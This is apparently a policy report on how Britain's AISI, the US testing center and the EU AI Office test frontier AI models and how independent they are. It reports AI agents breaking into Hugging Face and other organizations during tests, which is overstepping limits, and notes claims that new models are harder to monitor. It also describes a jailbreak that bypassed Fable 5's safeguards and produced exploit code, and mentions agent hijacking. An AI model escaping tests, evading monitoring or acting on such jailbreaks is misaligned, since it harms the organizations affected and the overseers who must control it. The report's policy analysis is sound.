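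A law requiring tests before a model goes on sale in Britain would do more but still have gaps. Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organizations at first, so such a law would not have covered it. The US government might also forbid American developers to give the early access that Britain required. Britain could then bar them from selling there, but much of the economic harm would fall on British businesses. A legal right of access would therefore help AISI more when a company is reluctant than when the US government objects.

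### Does cooperation get better access?

AISI's supporters can argue that goodwill gets it cooperation that a law might not. OpenAI turned off its models' safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, which no outsider could have done. AISI says its relationships with companies also give it "privileged access" to how they develop their models and let it support their safety decisions. An engineer who trusts the testers may tell them about a problem that a legal demand for documents would not uncover. Companies that expect penalties tend to send lawyers and answer only the question asked. The FAA's experience with Boeing shows that a regulator with strong legal powers can still miss important information.

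Cooperation also lets AISI change its tests whenever models change, without waiting for new regulations. Its staff have influence inside government that doesn't depend on legal powers over companies, and they can get a technical warning to the head of government at a speed few regulators can match. On November 29, 2026, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows that Burnham read from the letter to a committee of MPs the next day.

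The opposing argument is that AISI needs the companies more than they need it. If cooperation ended, a developer would lose useful free testing and some good publicity, while AISI would lose what distinguishes it from a university department. AISI's early account of its methods describes outside evaluators both as an independent check on companies' claims and as "a constructive partner" to the developers. An evaluator can fill both roles until the results are bad and the company wants to release the model anyway. Many of AISI's leading researchers also come from the companies they test, so they may share the developers' view of which risks are serious. Carpenter and Moss would call this cultural capture.

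There is little public evidence that AISI has softened a finding. It published the limits of its Mythos tests, and its reports on safeguards are unflattering to the whole industry. But AISI chose which results to publish, and a softened report would look much like an honest one. There is much stronger evidence that AISI depends on the companies than that they have captured it. The events of September showed that AISI can lose its access at short notice even when its staff are skilled and its relations with the companies are good.

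Britain could add a legal minimum while keeping most of the benefits of cooperation. It could require developers to give AISI a model, with its safeguards off, a fixed number of days before releasing it in Britain, and leave deeper access to negotiation. It could also publish a rule on what companies may remove from reports. Developers might then offer less beyond the minimum, but that risk seems worth taking because the public most needs a test when a company would rather not have one.

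### A discovery Britain could judge

In early December 2026, the British government had to assess a claim that AI companies would not explain in public. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on December 2 that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography in use. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that unreleased models had found the weaknesses. They withheld their methods and plan to switch their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

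Outside researchers could not check any of this. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3 that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid." He would not name the algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He also said the discovery was separate from research Anthropic had published that Monday about a theoretical quantum attack on the newer cryptography.

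Britain was in a good position to make that judgment because it had employed cryptographers for generations. GCHQ's mathematicians invented public-key cryptography in secret in the early 1970s, a few years before academics published the same idea. The agency also has staff with security clearances and a long-established channel for exchanging secrets with the NSA. AISI had to build its equivalent from almost nothing in three years. British experts are among the few people outside the companies who could have checked the attack, but Whitehouse's remarks don't make clear whether they did or whether they accepted the NSA's conclusion.

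A cryptographic attack is also easier to check than most safety claims. An expert who has the details can follow the mathematics or run the attack on a small example, without the AI model that found it. A claim that a model's safeguards hold, or that it has no hidden objectives, can't be checked this way. Decades of state expertise in codebreaking therefore don't transfer directly to testing AI, although they help in judging what a model's discoveries mean.

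The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When asked who had made it, Whitehouse referred the question to the NSA. Britain thus depended on Washington for the information, much as AISI had depended on it for access in September. The models involved were unreleased, and a model can make a discovery like this one while only its developer is using it. Tests timed to the model's release would come too late.

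## The US testing center and the emergency restrictions of 2026

The US Commerce Department both tests frontier models and can stop their release. Its testing center, CAISI, examines models that developers agree to share. The department also enforces export controls, which it used in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In principle, the US government therefore has its own experts and the legal power that Britain's AISI lacks, but the center lost its director and stopped publishing its findings that summer.

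### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the center in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. Its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements did not make the testing public or cover every frontier developer.

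In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes this as a shift in emphasis away from safety. The center renegotiated the two agreements to fit the administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It took its current name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026. President Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

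Under the agreements, developers often send the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities. In May 2026, CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That number is hard to compare with the roughly 30 models AISI tested in 2024 and 2025, because one model may get several evaluations. As in Britain, no law requires developers to keep sharing their models.

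### Checking a Chinese developer's claims

The center's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good example of its published work. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases its models' weights. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 appeared roughly level with the best American models.

The center tested V4 in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five areas, as Hong reported for Digital Today. It had committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick tests after seeing how V4 did. For tasks that take many steps, it ran the model in a standard agent program from AISI's Inspect software. It capped the text the model could process at 1 million "weighted" tokens for two benchmarks and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model fixes real software bugs.

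V4 lagged behind American models on benchmarks that the center ran but DeepSeek had not reported. Overall, the center put V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, though ahead of every other Chinese model it had assessed. DeepSeek's figures may all have been correct, but its choice of tests made the model look better than it was, and a tester that only reran those tests would have missed this.

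Benchmarks fixed in advance might still favor skills that American developers train for. The eight-month figure also reduces uneven results to one number. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* lists mathematics, software engineering and natural science as V4's strongest areas. The token caps are better suited to ranking models than to judging how dangerous they are. AISI allowed Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack. The two token counts are not equivalent, but a determined attacker could use more tokens than the center did.

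In July 2026, the center published a similar assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) compared the developer's claims with its own results and rated the model about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In a 2025 report on earlier DeepSeek models, which also covered security, NIST found those models far more susceptible than American ones to "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

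Anyone can download these Chinese models, so the center needed no permission to test them, and the developers could not delay or edit the reports. The US government probably also welcomed the finding that Chinese models lag. A harder test of the center's independence would be publishing a damaging report on an American model that it could examine only with the developer's consent. The center published joint reports with AISI on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model in late 2024, but the public knows little about most of the more than 40 evaluations.

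### No permanent director and no public reports

The center gets $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried on November 8, 2026. NIST's figure is slightly higher. At the price Brundage and colleagues estimated for the most limited kind of audit, $10 million would pay for about 17 to 33 such audits a year, with nothing left for research.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired one and removed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

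By August the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. It had not resumed by November. By then OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. OpenAI had held back a model earlier that summer while the center ran extra tests on it, and a larger staff would presumably finish such tests sooner.

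Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved, and that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics of the arrangement fear that politics will influence decisions on issues such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry.

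Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience gives this view some support, because AISI's directors could get a warning about AI development to the prime minister within a day. Even excellent reports may have no effect if nobody senior listens to the agency. But the center could brief the White House and still publish. The informality of the reporting is more worrying, because there may be no record if an official asks the center to soften or hold back a finding. The extra money was still only a possibility in November.

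### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems.

On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The department required a license for each such transfer under a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

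Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had given no details of the security concern in its letter and had so far offered only verbal evidence. The company agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also builds competing models, so it had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to embarrass it.

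Anthropic then tested whether the technique had unlocked abilities that other models lacked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models tested, including Anthropic's own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit. If these results are right, the order kept very little from attackers that they couldn't get from other models.

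But Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product, and the comparison covers only what Amazon had found by then. The government might reasonably have worried that a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one. Before the release, testers inside and outside the company, including US officials and AISI, had spent thousands of hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. They found none, though Anthropic expects someone will eventually find one.

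A bypass alone is a poor reason to recall a model, because AISI's testers had found one for every system they examined. Officials needed to judge how much the bypass helped an attacker, and it is not publicly clear who made that judgment before June 12.

The center's experts did examine the safeguards, during the negotiations that followed if not earlier. Anthropic reports that they tested both the original version and an improved one and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This verdict is strange, because the safeguards' supposed weakness had just led to hundreds of millions of people losing access to a product. Either the experts gave it too late to affect the order, or officials gave it little weight. The public also heard the verdict from Anthropic, whose safeguards the experts had tested.

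### How Anthropic got its models back

Senior Anthropic executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, negotiated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. On June 26 Lutnick allowed some "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

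Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Success against one known technique is weak evidence that the classifier will stop the next one. Lutnick formally based his decision to end the controls on an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that handles export controls, of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. He wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

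Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models and safeguards, assign its own technical staff to work beside them, and supply "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. That help is valuable to a center with $10 million a year, but it means the center may test Anthropic's models on computing power that the company provided and could withdraw.

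Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could learn of it. These criteria are sensible, and the government had no public ones. But if officials adopt the scale, the companies will have written the standard for judging when their own safeguards have failed. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed had a similar worry when companies published their voluntary safety policies.

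### The pressure on OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month.

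| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Export-control order | Request from the White House |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Reason officials gave | A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | "Mythos-like" capability |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody for two weeks, then over 100 US organizations for Mythos 5 | About 20 companies that the government had approved |
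| The center's part | Tested the old and new safeguards | Ran additional tests |
| End | Controls lifted June 30 | Public release July 9 |

The center had a clearer role in this case. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it carried out the extra tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. People who know a model well can help testers avoid mistakes, but they can also explain away a bad result, and outsiders have no record of these discussions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company made "many changes" during the talks. Without a public report, outsiders can't tell whether those changes fixed a danger the center had found.

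Final decisions seem to have involved more senior officials. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also took part. All three are political appointees, and none runs a testing laboratory.

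A White House official denied that the administration had cleared anything and said that decisions about a release "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI also described its limited release as a response to a request. But refusing would have been risky, because the government had just taken its main competitor's best models offline. OpenAI complied but objected, saying in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, complained that the country was now regulating AI without clear rules, which left each company to negotiate for itself.

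### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The administration had begun to write rules shortly before these events. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
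2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

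The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattacks would fall outside the process. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply with the order. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, so the government could have longer to find problems before a general release. But unlike the FDA, it has no right to delay the release if it finds a problem.

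An earlier draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The change to 30 days brought the order closer to what they wanted. Anthropic says that it worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach, so at least one developer had ample opportunity to make its case. That is evidence of access, but it doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Officials were also fighting over how strict the program should be, which could explain the shorter period even without pressure from companies.

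The order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a licensing or preclearance requirement, but it leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. Commerce could therefore demand an export license from Anthropic ten days later without breaking the order. Officials have overstated the order by describing it as a ban on compulsory licensing. The government could still use a compulsory power on a developer that has taken part in the voluntary process. The law firm Ropes & Gray also warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the voluntary steps could become expectations that companies feel bound to meet.

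The Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear who will supply the resources for the tests. The order also called for hiring more cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment program. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the program had brought in only ten people in about six months.

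### Can the NSA check its own standard?

The NSA is a sensible choice for hacking tests because it has cleared staff, secure computers and long experience attacking and defending networks. If it published its test questions, developers could train their models on them and hostile governments could learn what American officials worry about most. CAISI has much less experience with this work, and the order gives its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role.

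Even so, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, which leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The order is somewhat ambiguous, since the "determination" it assigns to the director could mean only deciding where the threshold lies. But it names no one else to judge individual models, so the Federation's reading is probably how the process would work.

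Suppose a new model scores just above the threshold the director has set. If the administration wants the model on the market quickly, the director could conclude that the tests were too strict and raise the threshold. If the administration wants to pressure the developer of a model that scores just below the threshold, he could lower it. In either case the public would see neither the score nor the threshold. A second body that applied the standard would at least notice the change.

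The NSA may also want to use the models it assesses, which would give it a reason to stay on good terms with their developers. A presidential memorandum of June 5 told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

The Federation also objects that the order contains no public criteria for trusted partners. Early access is valuable to companies because it helps them fix their own software or get ahead of competitors. In June, the government helped decide which companies, about 20 in all, could use GPT-5.6 while everyone else waited. Without public criteria, a company that officials left out could not tell whether the reason was its security or its lack of the right connections.

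The Federation proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does, and that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess models before the agencies make the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money and could probably contradict Anthropic or OpenAI without fear. But they might hesitate to contradict the NSA's director, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would designate the assessors and already pays for much of their work.

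### Independence from companies and from politicians

The Federation's proposal illustrates that protecting a tester from companies does not protect it from politicians, and CAISSI needs protection from both. Developers decide whether to share their models, and they send staff and may supply computing power for the tests. The administration chooses CAISSI's director, can remove him within days, and can keep the center's findings private.

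Some measures reduce one danger but increase the other. Public money frees a testing center from the companies it tests, but it gives the officials who control the budget more influence over the center. Removing a director with a background at Anthropic, as the Commerce Department did in April, might reduce one company's influence, but it also shows the next director how easily the government can replace him.

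Political control can help companies or hurt them. The critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that the White House would mute findings as a favor to the industry. But in June, the government shut down Anthropic's best product on evidence that the company considered trivial. Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration for months. In March, the Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. At the time of the shutdown, Anthropic was also preparing to go public.

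Public evidence does not settle whether the June order was a punishment. Two facts count against it: the government also pressured OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud, and the controls ended quickly. But the government ordered Anthropic to comply, while it only made a request of OpenAI. If the government had published a standard and the center's test results, outsiders could have compared the two cases and seen whether officials treated both companies alike.

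The center would also need different legal protections against developers and politicians. It needs a right to obtain models and enough public money to run its own tests, so that it doesn't depend on developers. To limit political interference, it needs a director whom politicians cannot dismiss without cause, a duty to publish its results by a fixed date, and a reviewer outside the administration who checks what officials remove for security reasons. The Congressional Research Service lists proposals in Congress that would require testing of some models before release, but a right to test would not have kept the center publishing in the summer of 2026. That weakness will matter more if plans to rebuild CAISSI as the supervisor of an industry-funded regulator go ahead.

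## The EU AI Office: legal powers and a code drafted with the companies

The European Union can compel an AI developer to open a model for testing, which neither Britain's AISI nor the US testing center can do. The European Commission, the EU's executive, holds this power and uses it through its AI Office. The AI Act's rules cover providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, including the frontier developers, must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

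### How the office can check a claim

Suppose a developer states that its safeguards stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The office could check this in five steps:

1. Under Article 91 of the Act, it demands the documents that the developer has to keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying.
2. Under Article 92, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so. It first has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
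3. For that evaluation, it requires access through an interface that accepts queries, or by other technical means, including source code.
4. Under Article 93, it orders the developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk. In the most extreme case it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Under Article 101, the Commission fines the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

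For Alphabet, a 3 percent fine would exceed €9 billion, as Christoph calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). A developer also risks a fine for giving misleading information or refusing access.

The office can't demand access to a model for a routine check. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it evaluate compliance only when the information it has already gathered is insufficient. That condition doesn't apply to investigations of systemic risk, so it probably isn't a serious limit for frontier models.

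In July 2026 the European Commission specified in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) that "access" can include the model's weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see. This white-box access would allow the probes and activation patching that Seth and Sankarapu want. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the evaluation where that is necessary to keep the tests confidential, which is the kind of protection Brundage and colleagues had called for.

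The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if the case is urgent and the developer appears to have broken the Act. This comes close to the FDA's power over drugs, except that an AI developer can release its model unless the Commission intervenes first.

The AI Office could receive its first detailed account of a dangerous model after customers have started using it. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, but the notice need not contain test results. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice send the office a full safety report by the day of release, though in some circumstances they can take another 15 business days.

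Many cases may end in a settlement. Christoph points out that a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and then close the case. EU competition law works similarly. Settling saves years of litigation, but the office still has to judge whether the promised fix will work, and it would be negotiating with people who know the model far better than it does.

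### What the office has used so far

The providers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on August 2, 2026. Between those dates, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The powers over general-purpose models started on schedule, and the official text of Article 92, updated to July 27, shows no amendment. The version of the Omnibus under negotiation in May would make the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms.

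| Power | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demand information | Requests from August 24; more questions for OpenAI and Anthropic in November |
| Evaluate a model and require access | None |
| Order corrective measures | None |
| Fine | None |

The office sent its first formal requests three weeks after it got its powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's approach up to then as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the office had asked some of the most advanced developers how they keep people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The office also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what the companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE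 demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the office asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

Virkkunen at first declined to name the companies. In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The requests came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic admitted that its models had similarly got into three organizations during tests.

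By November the Commission was asking follow-up questions about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

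Fifteen weeks after its first requests, the office was still at the first of the five steps. That is not slow for EU enforcement. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. But OpenAI released several new models in September 2026 alone, so a two-year case would end with a ruling on a model that few people still use.

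### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The investigations also face a legal objection, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the law clearly doesn't cover testing and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the interview, also reports an unnamed Commission official's answer that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

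The comparison is sensible as policy, but a virus doesn't have to be "placed on the market" before health law applies to it. Scannell's reading seems closer to the text. If a court agreed with him, the office would have little power over models that developers use only internally, which are often their most capable.

The dispute matters less for the information requests, because OpenAI and Anthropic also sell models in the EU, and the office can ask how they control those models' risks. An escape during testing is good evidence about a company's security, even if the escape itself did not breach the Act.

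### A safety unit of about 40 people

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in the spring of 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office also has units for robotics, health and promoting innovation. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, so the two sources may define the unit differently.

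When enforcement began, the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Forkast describes what is probably the same expansion as 40 contract posts, which would bring the AI Office to about 165 people. The posts are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so only some of the new staff will be able to test a model.

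Forty people can do 480 person-months of work a year. If the safety unit did nothing but test models, they could test about 12 a year at the low end of the estimates Stein and colleagues collected, and one at the high end. But they also have to read companies' reports and prepare legal cases. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people between them. The think tank Pour Demain later recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

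Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* explains why recruitment was slow in 2025. Job postings offered $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries are worth more than they look, but AISI advertised higher ones and frontier developers pay far more. The Commission hires only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance 27 nationalities, whereas AISI can employ people from nearly anywhere. Applicants also waited months for an answer, and some took other jobs in the meantime.

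The office attracted some well-qualified people, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. But at least two of its staff moved to AISI in 2025. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in autumn 2025. The office has since filled it.

The office can buy some of the expertise it lacks. In July 2025 it invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help in six parts. Five each covered one kind of risk: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents. The contractors are paid with public money rather than by developers, although they may have other contracts with developers.

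The July 2026 regulation requires the Commission to consider such ties before it appoints an outside expert. The Commission must look at whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the past 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would exclude many of the few organizations that have tested frontier models.

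A developer can object to an expert's independence or competence, but it can't veto the appointment. The Commission may dismiss the expert only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert lacks either, or if the expert's circumstances change or security lapses. This seems a good balance, because a company can point out that an evaluator also works for its main competitor but can't reject evaluators until it finds a friendly one.

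### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the office. The Commission selects up to 60 members from those who apply, for renewable two-year terms. Members need expertise in AI and must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Commission must also ensure a fair balance of gender and geography. Members declare their interests publicly and may not take instructions from anyone. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës.

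The panel has one formal power over frontier models, called a "qualified alert". It can send the office an alert if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

- a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU
- a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, so that its developer should be following the stricter rules

The alert must name a contact at the developer and give the facts and the panel's reasons. The office then informs the AI Board and may use any of its powers, including the power to conduct an evaluation. Under *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (SpringLex, 2024), the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs for its work. This gives experts outside the Commission a legal route for raising concerns about a model, which Britain and the United States don't offer.

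In both cases, however, the Commission decides whether to act. The panel can't itself demand documents or order tests, and its members are chosen by the officials it might want to criticize. Its independence from companies is better protected than its independence from the Commission. Alerts would be harder to ignore if the office had to publish each one, with any necessary cuts and a reply.

In October the panel's experts told Virkkunen that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report. They also feared that many incidents go unreported. This was a general warning given at a meeting. Issuing an alert that names a model and its developer will be a harder test for the panel.

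### Drafting the code of practice

The Act sets out developers' duties in general terms. For example, it requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art but doesn't specify which ones. The details are in a code of practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, two months after the deadline. Companies can choose to sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have to show this in some other way.

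Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, wrote the code in four working groups. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. About 1,000 participants, including companies, researchers, campaign groups and copyright holders, commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025.

Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The Commission said this was because the code was mainly addressed to the providers, and it promised to share the minutes with the other participants.

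In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that the workshops gave providers privileged access. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI were among the companies invited. Civil society groups mostly met the chairs in large online sessions, where they could do little more than vote on which questions to ask. The Commission replied that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with workshops reserved for providers, although everyone could comment on the drafts in writing.

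The Commission had good reason to consult providers separately, because a rule about access to a model's internals may be unworkable for reasons that only the engineers who run the model can explain. But it could have invited a few independent evaluators to the same workshops to challenge what the engineers said.

### Did the code get weaker?

Privileged access doesn't prove that the companies changed the code. Birhane and colleagues say it grew weaker at each stage, and the published drafts give a mixed answer. On outside evaluation, the duty became more definite:

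- The first draft had a general commitment to independent expert assessment during a model's lifetime, with much of the detail still open.
- The third draft required an outside assessment before release, unless the developer could show that the model was at least about as safe as an earlier one.
- The final code requires outside evaluators unless the new model is similarly safe or safer, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified.

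The first exception should rarely apply to a true frontier model, because it excludes any model that scores higher than the earlier one on benchmarks for the relevant danger. The second is looser, because the developer decides whether the people who answer its public call for evaluators are qualified. The code suggests keeping that call open for 20 business days. The developer also chooses which evaluators to appoint, and often pays them. Stein and colleagues would accept that arrangement only under conditions that frontier AI does not meet.

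The critics have a better case on discrimination. The early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess, and the third draft moved it to an optional list. Showing capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard would require evidence that the chairs made the change because companies asked for it. The chairs may instead have concluded that discrimination depends more on how a business uses a model than on how capable the model is.

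### Who signed

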